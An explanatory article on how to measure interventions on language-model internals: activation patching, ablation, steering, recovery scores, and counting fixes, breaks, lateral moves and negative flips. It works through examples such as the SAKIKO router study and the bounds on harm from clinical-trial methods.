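# Counting fixes and breaks when judging interventions on a language model's internals

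## What is an intervention on a model's internals, and what counts as a fix or a break?

A language model turns a prompt into an answer through a very large number of intermediate calculations. An intervention on its internals is a deliberate change to some of the numbers these calculations produce, made while the model runs. The experimenter then compares the output with the unaltered model's. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their behaviour, use interventions to test explanations. For example, if a certain part of the network supplies the name of a city, altering that part should change the city the model names. Others use the same techniques to correct a model's mistakes without retraining it.

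An experiment usually tests an intervention on many prompts, and the effect varies between them. The intervention can turn a wrong answer into a right one (a fix) on one prompt and a right answer into a wrong one (a break) on another. Papers often combine these effects into a single average. Counting fixes and breaks separately requires a few definitions, which depend on a rough picture of what a model computes.

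### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these vectors. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for teaching these methods to non-experts and uses "activation" to mean the vector at one layer and one token position.

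Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information between positions, so the calculation at one token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each of which learns which tokens to draw on and what to carry over. The MLP processes each position separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the state after layer ℓ as

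h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1)),

where F is whatever that layer computes. The final vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added on the way. From the final vector at the last position the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. After "The Colosseum is in the city of", a competent model gives "Rome" the highest score.

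### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. For example, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" differs from the Colosseum prompt in a single fact. The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records the answer, "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one, and all later layers compute from the replacement. If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved activation contained something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Lincroft and colleagues changed "Rome" to "Paris" by patching in a single activation from layer 20, taken at the token "Tower".

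Such a test reveals different things depending on the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the language of the text, but might not affect its knowledge of landmarks.

Patching can go in either direction between a clean run, which shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted run, which lacks it. Suppose the behaviour is answering "Rome" and the corrupted run uses the Eiffel Tower prompt. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore "Rome". Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary, in which case "Rome" disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and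 insist that the two are not symmetric. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary, for example where another component can do the same job. Restoring the answer is also weaker evidence about earlier layers than it may seem, because an activation saved at layer 20 of the clean run already includes the effects of the clean layers before it.

Whether an intervention counts as a fix or a break depends on which answer is being studied. In the Eiffel Tower demonstration, the same copy is a break if that answer is "Rome" and a fix if it is "Paris".

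To express a partial restoration, van Duijn and colleagues give the formula

effect = (P(patched) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted)),

where P is the probability of the clean answer in each run. If "Rome" has probability 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.68 after patching, the effect is 0.66/0.88, or 0.75. A value near 1 means that the patch restored nearly all of the behaviour.

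Ablation removes a component's contribution to the model's computation. On the Colosseum prompt, the experimenter might replace one attention head's output with zeros, run the remaining layers as usual, and check whether the model still outputs "Rome". Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice because it has no special meaning inside the model. Mean ablation instead substitutes the head's average output over a set of texts. Resample ablation substitutes its output on another prompt, which is the same operation as noising. All three methods are less precise than a well-chosen patch. The activations on this prompt reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location, and zeroing one can disturb any of these. Zeroing can also give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, and the model may stop outputting "Rome" for that reason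 alone. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, notes this limitation for zero ablation in particular. A narrower form of ablation removes only the part of an activation h that lies along one direction d. If d has length 1, the new activation is h − (h·d)d.

In steering, the experimenter adds or subtracts a chosen direction and leaves the rest of the activation in place. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a common method. Suppose a weak model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris". The experimenter collects many statements of fact, each in a true and a false version ("The Colosseum is in the city of Rome", "The Colosseum is in the city of Paris"), and records the activation at the last token of each. The average difference, true minus false, is the steering vector μ. The experimenter then runs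 the original prompt and replaces the activation h at the same layer with h + λμ, where the multiplier λ sets the strength and a negative λ reverses the direction. If this works, the answer becomes "Rome". In its simplest form, steering adds the same vector on every prompt, including those the model already completed correctly, so it can also make correct answers wrong.

### The scores behind the answer

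The model answers either "Rome" or "Paris", but the scores behind the answer, called logits, vary continuously. The logit difference is the score for one answer minus the score for the other, here logit(Rome) − logit(Paris). If the difference is 0, the two answers are equally probable, and if it is 2, "Rome" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "Paris".

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability or accuracy. The residual stream is a sum, so a component that adds a given vector to it tends to shift the logit difference by about the same amount, whatever its starting value. Adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They also warn that a patch that only damages the model pulls all the logits closer together. In a corrupted run, where the wrong answer usually starts far ahead, this looks like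 progress toward the right answer, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

The margin is the logit difference that an intervention must overcome to change the answer. If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 logits, an intervention that shifts the difference by 3 towards "Rome" doesn't change the answer. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found an extreme case in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, which studies the plus and minus signs that models write in the middle of a calculation. In the model Phi-4, they ablated the fifteen layers that contributed most to a wrong sign in matrix determinants. This reduced the sign's lead by 1.34 logits, against a median margin of 17.8. The effect is measurable, but it would hardly show up in a count of changed answers.

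A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing the model. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and uses the total to predict some property of the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how early studies used probes to test whether a layer's activations held information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. In intervention studies, researchers can use a probe's weights as a direction along which to steer, and its output to choose which inputs to steer.

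However, a successful probe is weak evidence about mechanism. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that the model may not use information that a probe can decode. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) found a gap between decoding and steering in models' decisions about whether to call an external tool, such as a flight search. Their probe was about equally accurate across the intermediate layers, but the effect of steering dropped sharply from one layer to another.

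### The before-and-after table

To count fixes and breaks, the experimenter runs every case twice, once without the intervention and once with it, and marks each answer right or wrong. Each case then falls into one of four cells. The table below uses invented counts for 200 questions about the locations of landmarks.

| | Right with the intervention | Wrong with the intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
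| **Right without it** | Kept right: 108 | Break: 12 | 120 |
| **Wrong without it** | Fix: 24 | Still wrong: 56 | 80 |
| **Total** | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The fix rate is the number of fixes divided by the cases that were wrong at baseline, that is, without the intervention: 24/80, or 30%. The break rate is the number of breaks divided by the cases that were right at baseline: 12/120, or 10%. The net effect is fixes minus breaks, here +12, which raises accuracy from 60% to 66%. If a is the baseline accuracy, the three are related by

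change in accuracy = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate,

and in the example 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.10 gives the same 6 points.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) use these definitions in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, where they correct models' classifications of clinical notes. Other denominators are possible, such as only the cases on which a selective intervention acted. A count also needs a rule for outputs that are not answers. Sakib and colleagues leave out cases where the original model gave none of the permitted answers, but they count a non-answer after the intervention as wrong. If the original model answered correctly and the intervention makes it produce gibberish, that therefore counts as a break.

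Papers use different terms for fixes and breaks. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists flips from correct to incorrect, and from incorrect to correct, alongside the net change in accuracy. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses "converted" and "regressed" for changes in whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a cue, rather than in whether its answer is correct. The table can be used for any target that a case either meets or misses.

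When a question has more than two possible answers, the model can make a lateral move, from one wrong answer to another. This can't happen with only two, because any change from the wrong answer gives the right one. The 56 cases in the "still wrong" cell might include 10 in which the model switched from "Paris" to "Athens" when the correct answer was "Rome", and these switches would not change accuracy.

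Li and Li gave their models four options: call a tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly, or decline. In Phi-3.5-mini, their intervention acted on 200 wrong decisions. It corrected 107, moved 46 to another wrong option, and left 47 unchanged. In their example, a model was about to search for flights but, after the intervention, asks the user a question instead. If the user had left out the departure city, this is a fix. If no available tool could provide what the user wanted, the model should have declined, so the change is a lateral move from one wrong option to another. If the request was already complete, it is a break. The same change in behaviour can be a fix, a lateral move or a break, so classifying it requires knowing the right answer in each case.

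### Backfires and breaks

An intervention backfires on an input when it pushes the model in the opposite direction to the one intended, whether or not the answer changes. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such inputs anti-steerable and identifies them by the sign of the change in the logit difference. The next table gives four invented cases in which the intervention is meant to favour "Rome", the right answer, over "Paris", the only alternative.

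| Logit difference before | After | Shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +3 | Backfire | Kept right |
| +1 | −1 | Backfire | Break |
| −4 | −1 | As intended | Still wrong |
| −1 | +1 | As intended | Fix |

In the first row, the intervention shifts the logit difference toward the wrong answer, but the margin is large enough that the model still answers correctly. In the third row, the shift is toward the right answer but too small to correct the model's mistake. Neither row counts as a fix or a break, because only shifts that cross zero do. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such threshold measures for exploratory work, since several components may each contribute to an answer while the measure credits only the one that pushes the result past the threshold. They accept accuracy for confirming a result, because what ultimately matters is whether the model gets the question right. A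 study can report both the logit difference and the counts, since they measure different things.

An intervention can also break a correct answer without backfiring. In Llama-3.3-70B, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a direction that favours minus signs, to remove minus signs the model had written by mistake in determinants. At the strongest setting, the subtraction also overturned 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. It moved those 131 answers away from minus, as intended, but this made them wrong.

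This works very badly as a repair, but it is informative as an explanation because it indicates that the direction represents "minus" and does not distinguish a mistaken minus from a correct one. "Harm" in this setting therefore means a spoiled case, judged against a stated target, and whether it matters depends on the purpose. Sakib and colleagues write of diagnosis that "changing a correct clinical prediction is itself a harm". But an experimenter who copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original was necessary is looking for a break.

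## What can a net effect hide?

A net effect stays the same if an intervention produces one more fix and one more break. A gain of two percentage points can therefore come from an intervention that fixed 2% of the answers and broke none, or from one that flipped more than half of them between right and wrong. The net effect also depends on how accurate the model was before the intervention, so the same fix and break rates can give a gain on one set of questions and a loss on another.

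### Baseline accuracy and the break-even point

Write p for the baseline accuracy, f for the fix rate and b for the break rate. Fixes then make up (1 − p)f of all cases and breaks pb, so the formula given earlier becomes

change in accuracy = (1 − p)f − pb.

The change is zero when the two terms are equal, which means

f/b = p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that the model answers correctly at baseline. If the model is right half the time, f only has to exceed b. If it is right 90% of the time, f has to be more than nine times b, because there are nine right answers to break for every wrong one to fix. The next table applies a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 10% to three sets of 1,000 questions.

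| Baseline accuracy | Fixes | Breaks | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 50 | +10 points |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 90 | −6 points |

This intervention would look like a useful correction method if tested only at 50% accuracy, and a harmful one if tested only at 90%. When a model is already highly accurate, even a very good intervention has few mistakes to fix. If it fixed every mistake of a model that is right 99% of the time, a break rate just above 1% would still make it a net loss.

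The table holds f and b fixed while p changes, but real rates may change with p because each is an average over a particular set of cases. Suppose that on easy questions the baseline accuracy is 90%, the fix rate 50% and the break rate 5%, while on hard questions the baseline accuracy and both rates are 50%, 20% and 20%. A test with equal numbers of each has an overall fix rate of 25% and a break rate of about 10%. If 90% of the questions are easy, the overall rates become 39% and 6%, even though the rates for each kind of question are the same. The formula is exact for the cases on which the experimenter measured the rates. Using it to predict the effect on a different test or a more accurate model requires assuming that the rates stay the same.

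### How many breaks can two accuracies conceal?

Many results give only the accuracy before and after an intervention. Suppose these are 70% and 72% on 1,000 questions. The intervention may have fixed 20 wrong answers and broken no right ones. At the other extreme, it may have fixed all 300 wrong answers and broken 280 of the 700 right ones, which leaves 420 + 300 = 720 right. Breaks could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 28% of all cases, and the break rate could be as high as 40%.

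In general, if accuracy goes from p₀ to p₁, breaks as a share of all cases lie between

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

The lower limit holds because accuracy can't fall without at least that many breaks. The upper limit holds because every break was a right answer before and is a wrong answer afterwards. The range is narrow when accuracy is very high. If accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, for example, at most 1% of cases can be breaks. The range is widest when accuracy stays at 50%, because up to half of all cases can then be breaks. In some steering studies discussed later, many answers changed while accuracy barely moved. Net counts have the same limitation. The net gain of 55 in Li and Li's tool-choice study means there were at least 55 fixes, but the number of breaks can't be determined from that figure.

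Medical researchers can't avoid this problem. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies the "fraction negatively affected" by a treatment, which is the share of people who would have a good outcome without it and a bad outcome with it. This corresponds to breaks as a share of all cases. A clinical trial can't count these people, because researchers see each patient's outcome either with the treatment or without it, never both. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so researchers can estimate the average effect, but many different fractions can produce the same average. For example, if all four combinations of good and bad outcomes with and without treatment are equally common, the average effect is zero, but the treatment harms a quarter of the patients.

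Kallus proves that even unlimited data would not determine the fraction harmed, except in special cases, such as when patients' characteristics predict the outcome with certainty under one of the options. The data only give bounds, which are the ones above if we know nothing about the patients. Information about the patients can tighten them. Suppose recovery rises from 70% to 72% overall, but falls from 98% to 90% among the younger half of patients and rises from 42% to 54% among the older half. The treatment must then have harmed at least 8% of the younger patients, and the bounds on overall harm narrow from 0–28% to 4–26%.

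Kallus applied the method to an experiment on counselling for unemployed people in France. Switching from private to public counselling would have slightly increased the share of people who found work within six months. The lower bound on the fraction harmed was zero without information about the participants but above zero with it, so the switch would have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found a job.

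With a language model, an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the intervention, and so can count fixes and breaks instead of only bounding them. If the model chooses its words partly at random, though, two runs can also differ by chance. When researchers publish only the two accuracies, readers can only bound the counts, as they would in a trial. Readers can learn a little more if the results are split by subject, since a fall of 8 points in one subject means that at least 8% of its cases are breaks. Kallus notes that for outcomes with only two values, the average effect and the fraction harmed together summarise all the relevant information. A paper that already gives the baseline accuracy and the net effect therefore needs to add only the count of breaks for readers to fill in the whole before-and-after table.

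### Averages of continuous shifts

Logit differences contain more detail than right-or-wrong marks, but averaging them can hide just as much. Suppose an intervention shifts the logit difference towards the right answer by 10 on each of two prompts and away from it by 1 on each of eight others. The average shift is (20 − 8)/10 = +1.2, but the median is −1, because the intervention moved the logit difference the wrong way on 80% of the prompts.

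The effect on accuracy depends on the margins, which the average shift leaves out. If the model had the eight prompts right by 0.5 logits each and the other two wrong by 15, the intervention would break all eight and fix neither of the two, so accuracy would drop from 80% to zero. If the eight leads and two deficits were all 5 logits, the same shifts, still averaging +1.2, would break nothing and fix both mistakes, raising accuracy to 100%.

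### What does averaging recovery scores lose?

Patching studies often rescale the shift with the partial restoration formula given earlier, which divides the patched run's gain over the corrupted run by the clean run's gain over the corrupted run. The result is called a recovery score, and M, the quantity compared, can be a probability, a logit or a logit difference. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, study how models handle multiple-choice questions. They use the logit of the clean answer and average the score over all samples. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), on how models compare numbers, also scores each example before averaging, but uses logit differences. It notes that where a patch almost never produces the expected answer, the score measures only how far the logit difference moved.

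The score resembles a percentage but can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, explains that a patch scores above 1 if it overshoots the clean run and below 0 if it pushes the model in the opposite direction. One possible source of overshoot is a component that normally works against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an analysis that omits all such components can seem to recover the full behaviour with only half of the components that support it.

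The score can also mislead because of its denominator, which is the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. If that difference is small, a modest shift produces a very large score. If the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, the denominator is negative and the score changes sign.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) give three examples of this. They were looking for circuits, small sets of connections inside a model that are enough to reproduce its behaviour. To test a circuit, they kept its connections intact and replaced what passed through all the others with values from a corrupted prompt. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and questions from a multiple-choice test on marketing. M was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The published scores differ slightly from scores calculated from the rounded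 values.

| Question | M, clean prompt | M, corrupted prompt | M, circuit alone | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On question 1, the circuit overshot the full model by 0.14, and the score is large because the clean and corrupted runs were only 0.12 apart. On question 2, the circuit did worse than the full model did on either prompt, but it scored above 1 because the denominator was negative. On question 3, its result was far below the corrupted run's. None of the three circuits recovered close to 63% of the behaviour, although the average score of 0.63 looks like a respectable partial recovery.

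Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative. It divides the distance between the circuit and the full model by the size of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, then subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum of 0. The three questions then score 0, 0.68 and 0. This removes the extreme values, but it measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, not whether it is correct. On question 1 the circuit scores 0 because it favoured the right option more than the full model did.

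*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model that is not a transformer, uses a different correction. When the model is wrong on the original prompt, a higher score on the usual measure can mean the model has become more wrong, so the study divides by the absolute value of the gap. A positive score always means a shift towards the right answer. However, when the gap is negative, a patch that reproduces the clean run perfectly scores −1.

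The result also depends on whether a researcher averages the ratios for each prompt or sums the numerators and denominators before dividing. Suppose a patch restores 9 logits of a 10-logit gap on one prompt, but moves 1 logit the wrong way on another, where the gap is 0.1 logits. The ratios are 0.9 and −10, which average −4.55. Dividing the sums gives 8/10.1, or 0.79.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this choice changed the result for a well-known circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The researchers who discovered the circuit pooled the prompts before computing a percentage, and reported that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially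 higher figures. The percentages varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that this variation is mostly harmless. They measured how far each circuit's score was from 1 and found that the extreme values usually came from prompts on which the full model's behaviour was close to zero. The unscaled gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They therefore recommend the pooled ratio, which gives such prompts little weight. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also pools, dividing the average gain from steering by the average gain from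 a reference patch. Its score can exceed 1 because the reference is not an upper limit.

This is a good argument against reading much into one very large ratio, but pooling doesn't remove the cancellation. If two prompts each have a gap of 4 logits, and a patch shifts one by 8 and the other by 0, both ways of averaging give a perfect score of 1, although the patch overshot on one prompt and did nothing on the other. Small denominators also don't explain all the variation. Wu and colleagues themselves took a circuit that made GPT-2 favour plural verbs on one prompt and tried it on another. On the second prompt, the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones was +0.12 in the full model and −0.22 with the circuit. These values are not ratios, so a small denominator can't explain the change of sign.

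A researcher can keep the average and add a count. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies the confidence levels that models state in words, defines a percentage recovery and the share of trials in which the first output token differs from the clean run. Changes in opposite directions can't cancel out in the second measure, because each one adds to it. But it doesn't separate fixes from breaks, because it compares the output with the clean run and not with the truth.

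### When is the net effect enough?

Sometimes the net effect is all anyone needs. Suppose an archive uses a model to label 100,000 photographs and pays someone 10 cents to correct each wrong label. An intervention that raises accuracy from 70% to 72% removes 2,000 wrong labels and saves $200. The archive saves the same amount whether the intervention broke no labels or 28,000, because every wrong label costs the same to correct. The archive cares only about the total, not about which photographs are mislabeled.

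The argument weakens quickly if a break costs more than a fix saves. Let a break cost k times as much, and let B be breaks as a share of all cases. Fixes are then B + 0.02, and the net benefit per case, in units of one fix, is

(B + 0.02) − kB = 0.02 − (k − 1)B.

If k is 2, the intervention is worthwhile only when breaks affect fewer than 2% of cases. The two accuracies are consistent with any break rate from 0 to 28%, so they can't settle the decision. Breaks could well do more harm in practice, for instance if the archive had already checked and published some of the correct labels. Kallus gives fairness, reputation and operational problems as reasons to care about who is harmed even when the average effect is favourable.

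If the cases are not interchangeable, averages for each group may be enough. In the example with two age groups, treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 72%, but treating only the older patients gives (98% + 54%)/2, or 76%. Choosing whom to treat requires the average effect in each group, but not a count of individual harms. The same applies when the user can switch off an intervention on a model for certain kinds of question. Group averages still hide breaks that are scattered within a group, just as the overall average does.

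In research into mechanisms, the case for averages is that they support causal claims. Because the experimenter changes only the intervention, a difference in the average outcome on the tested prompts is the intervention's average effect on them. A net gain in accuracy also proves that at least that share of cases were fixes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) argues that the average proportional drop in logit difference reflects a patch's success better than the share of predictions it flips. That is reasonable in exploratory work, where counts of changed answers can miss real contributions.

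A component whose average effect is zero may still affect individual prompts, and one with a positive average may not help on a typical prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. Even the prompts within one test may rely on different mechanisms. When Wu and colleagues looked for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses to match verbs to their subjects, the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Averaging over both groups can measure the typical size of an effect, but the circuit with the highest average score may not be the one the model uses on any particular sentence.

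## Over which cases should fixes and breaks be counted?

In the example of 200 landmark questions, the intervention broke 12 answers. These are 6% of all the questions, 10% of the questions that the model had answered correctly, and 18% of the answers that were wrong afterwards. Researchers have used all three kinds of percentage, and have given the first two the same name. When an intervention acts on only some prompts, researchers have a further choice about which cases to count, which can make the break rate look several times higher.

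### Negative flips

The practice of counting breaks comes from software updates, where a new model replaces an old one. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. An updated photo-sorting program may make fewer mistakes than before, but each new mistake on an old photograph looks like a step backwards, and other software that relies on the old labels may stop working.

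Negative flips occurred even between models of equal accuracy. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a classifier, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the test images. Equal accuracy means equal numbers of fixes and breaks, so if one of the two answers was correct in each of those cases, switching from one copy to the other would break the answers on 5.2% of the images.

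That 5.2% is a negative flip rate as Yan and colleagues define it, with all cases in the denominator. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) brought the measure to language tasks, with the size of a "regression set" as the denominator. This set can be an ordinary test set or a collection of critical uses. The old model may already handle most of the critical uses well, which leaves more correct answers to break.

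A rate over all cases cannot exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare models of different accuracy. Yan and colleagues therefore also report a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. This product is the negative flip rate we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. For the two copies, the relative rate is 0.052/(0.783 × 0.217), or 0.31, so the switch breaks about a third as many images as unrelated mistakes would. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate alone. For the two copies, this gives 0.052/0.217, or 24%, which is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model did not make.

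By 2026 the term "negative flip rate" had two meanings. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define it as the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right. This suits their aim of predicting which answers an update will break, since an update can only break answers that were right. Three months later Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, used it to mean breaks divided by all answerable questions, as Yan and colleagues had.

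The rate over all cases equals the rate over previously right cases times the baseline accuracy, so the two are close for a very accurate model and move apart as accuracy falls. Sheng and Lu's tests include HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on which some of the old models had only a few dozen right answers. If a model solved 50 of the problems and an update broke 12 of those, the negative flip rate would be 24% by their definition (12 of 50) and 7% by the older one (12 of 164).

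A related measure, predictive churn, is the share of cases whose prediction changes at all, so it includes fixes and lateral moves as well as breaks. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) points out that if accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn could be anything from 1% to 19%. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, regard lateral moves as benign and count only breaks as "relevant churn". Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, disagree, because a user may have learned to cope with one mistake and has to start again if the model makes a different one. They propose an additional rate that counts breaks and lateral moves together.

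Churn depends on the denominator too. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two generations of the model Qwen 2,000 exam questions ten times each and looked for changes in accuracy larger than the variation between repeated answers. Accuracy changed by that much on 560 questions, improving on 306 and worsening on 254. Those 560 are 28% of all the questions, but 86% of the 652 on which this method could detect a change. Cacioli excluded the rest, on which both models' accuracy was exactly 0% or 100%.

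### How SAKIKO sorts the outcomes

A new model version answers every question again, but a steering method can act on only a minority of prompts. All of its breaks are then among the prompts it acted on, called the exposed cases. Li and Li built their audit method, SAKIKO, partly around this distinction and applied the method to the tool-choice task described earlier.

Their method trains a separate router for each kind of mistake, such as calling a tool when the right action is to decline. The router is a linear probe that decides when to steer. It learns to distinguish the model's mistakes of that kind from all the training decisions the model got right. The model processes a new prompt once, and the router reads an activation at the last token. If the router's score reaches a threshold, the model processes the prompt again with a steering vector for that kind of mistake added at an earlier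 layer. Otherwise the original decision stands.

The router has no access to the right answer, so it also flags some decisions that were already correct. The protocol sets the threshold at the lowest tested value where at least half of the flagged decisions are mistakes of the intended kind, so up to half could be something else.

SAKIKO then sorts the decisions into five outcomes: fixes, lateral moves and unchanged mistakes among the wrong decisions, and breaks and survivals among the right decisions on which the router fired. Li and Li define the target-hit rate as

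target-hit rate = fixes / (fixes + lateral moves),

that is, the share of changed mistakes that reached the right action. In a task with only two options, where lateral moves are impossible, it is always 100%.

The target-hit rate can distinguish interventions with nearly the same net effect. On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li compared steering with a simpler method that adjusts the scores of the four options directly. Steering had a net gain of 40, and adjusting the scores had a net gain of 39. Steering fixed 38 targeted mistakes and moved 14 laterally, a target-hit rate of 73%. Adjusting the scores fixed 37 and moved 21 laterally, a rate of 64%. The difference between the two rates was too small to rule out chance.

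### One result, several rates

Phi-3.5-mini has the most detailed result outside the later, preregistered tests. The model initially chose the right action on 264 of the 548 test prompts.

| Decision before steering | Router fired | Router did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | 200 (107 fixed, 46 moved laterally, 47 unchanged) | 84 | 284 |
| **Right** | 93 (52 broken, 41 kept) | 171 | 264 |
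| **Total** | 293 | 255 | 548 |

The fixes and lateral moves add up to 153 changed mistakes. The net gain of 55 raises accuracy from 48% to 58%. The same counts give quite different rates depending on the number of cases they are divided by.

| Denominator | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 107/548 = 19.5% | 52/548 = 9.5% |
| Cases wrong or right at baseline | 107/284 = 37.7% | 52/264 = 19.7% |
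| Exposed cases wrong or right at baseline | 107/200 = 53.5% | 52/93 = 55.9% |
| Mistakes that changed | 107/153 = 69.9% | – |

A user deciding whether to switch the system on would want the rates over all cases, because these determine how many answers improve and how many get worse. Someone who already relies on the model's right answers would find the 19.7% rate useful, since it is the chance that switching the system on will spoil one of them. The 55.9% rate applies when the router fires on a right decision, so it is the right figure for judging the steering itself or planning to combine it with another router.

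The two lower break rates are related by

break rate over all right cases = share of right cases exposed × break rate among exposed right cases.

For Phi-3.5-mini, the break rate over all right cases is 35.2% × 55.9% = 19.7%. A router that fires less often can therefore lower this rate even if steering still breaks the same share of the right cases it is applied to.

Comparing a fix rate and a break rate that have different denominators can also mislead. Among exposed cases, the fix rate was 53.5% and the break rate 55.9%, so steering was about as likely to spoil a right decision as to correct a wrong one. A target-hit rate of 69.9% next to a break rate of 19.7% makes the same intervention look fairly careful. The net gain came from the router, which exposed more than twice as many wrong decisions as right ones. When Li and Li removed the router in a separate run and steered every decision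 that matched one of the targeted wrong actions, the result changed from a net gain of 62 to a net loss of 32.

When Li and Li raised the threshold to 0.9, more than half of the exposed right decisions still broke. The router's confidence was about as high on the decisions that broke as on those that stayed right.

The number of breaks also varied much more than the net gain. Across five runs, some with different thresholds and steering strengths, the net gain stayed between 53 and 67 while breaks ranged from 16 to 52. The tables show the run with the most breaks. A later check of the project's records corrected the break rate for exposed cases from 52/264 to 52/93. The original denominator wrongly included every decision to which the router had assigned a kind of mistake, whether or not the router had fired.

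### Few breaks or few exposed cases?

On Qwen2.5-7B, the same approach produced 92 fixes and 13 breaks, a net gain of 79. It made about seven fixes per break, compared with two for Phi-3.5-mini. Only total counts are available for this experiment, so the target-hit rate and the exact break rate among exposed cases are unknown. But the router fired on 202 decisions, and at least 92 of them were wrong, because steering fixed that many. It therefore exposed at most 110 right decisions, and steering broke at least about 12% of those.

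The router fired on only six of Qwen3-8B's 211 right decisions. None of the 211 broke, which seems to be the best result, but six cases are too few to rule out a true break rate as high as 39%. Without the router, Li and Li applied the steering to 176 right decisions and broke 29 of them, or 16.5%. So the steering could break right decisions, and the router mostly kept it from being applied to them.

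### What did the random directions and the gate test?

A positive net gain doesn't show that the chosen steering direction is responsible. If the router selects mostly wrong decisions, even an arbitrary disturbance has more mistakes to fix than right answers to break. On Phi-3.5-mini, a random vector of the same size gave a net gain of 14, and so did the chosen vector with its sign reversed, both well below the chosen vector's 55. Adding the chosen vector at a different layer gave +3, and a vector meant for another kind of mistake gave −17.

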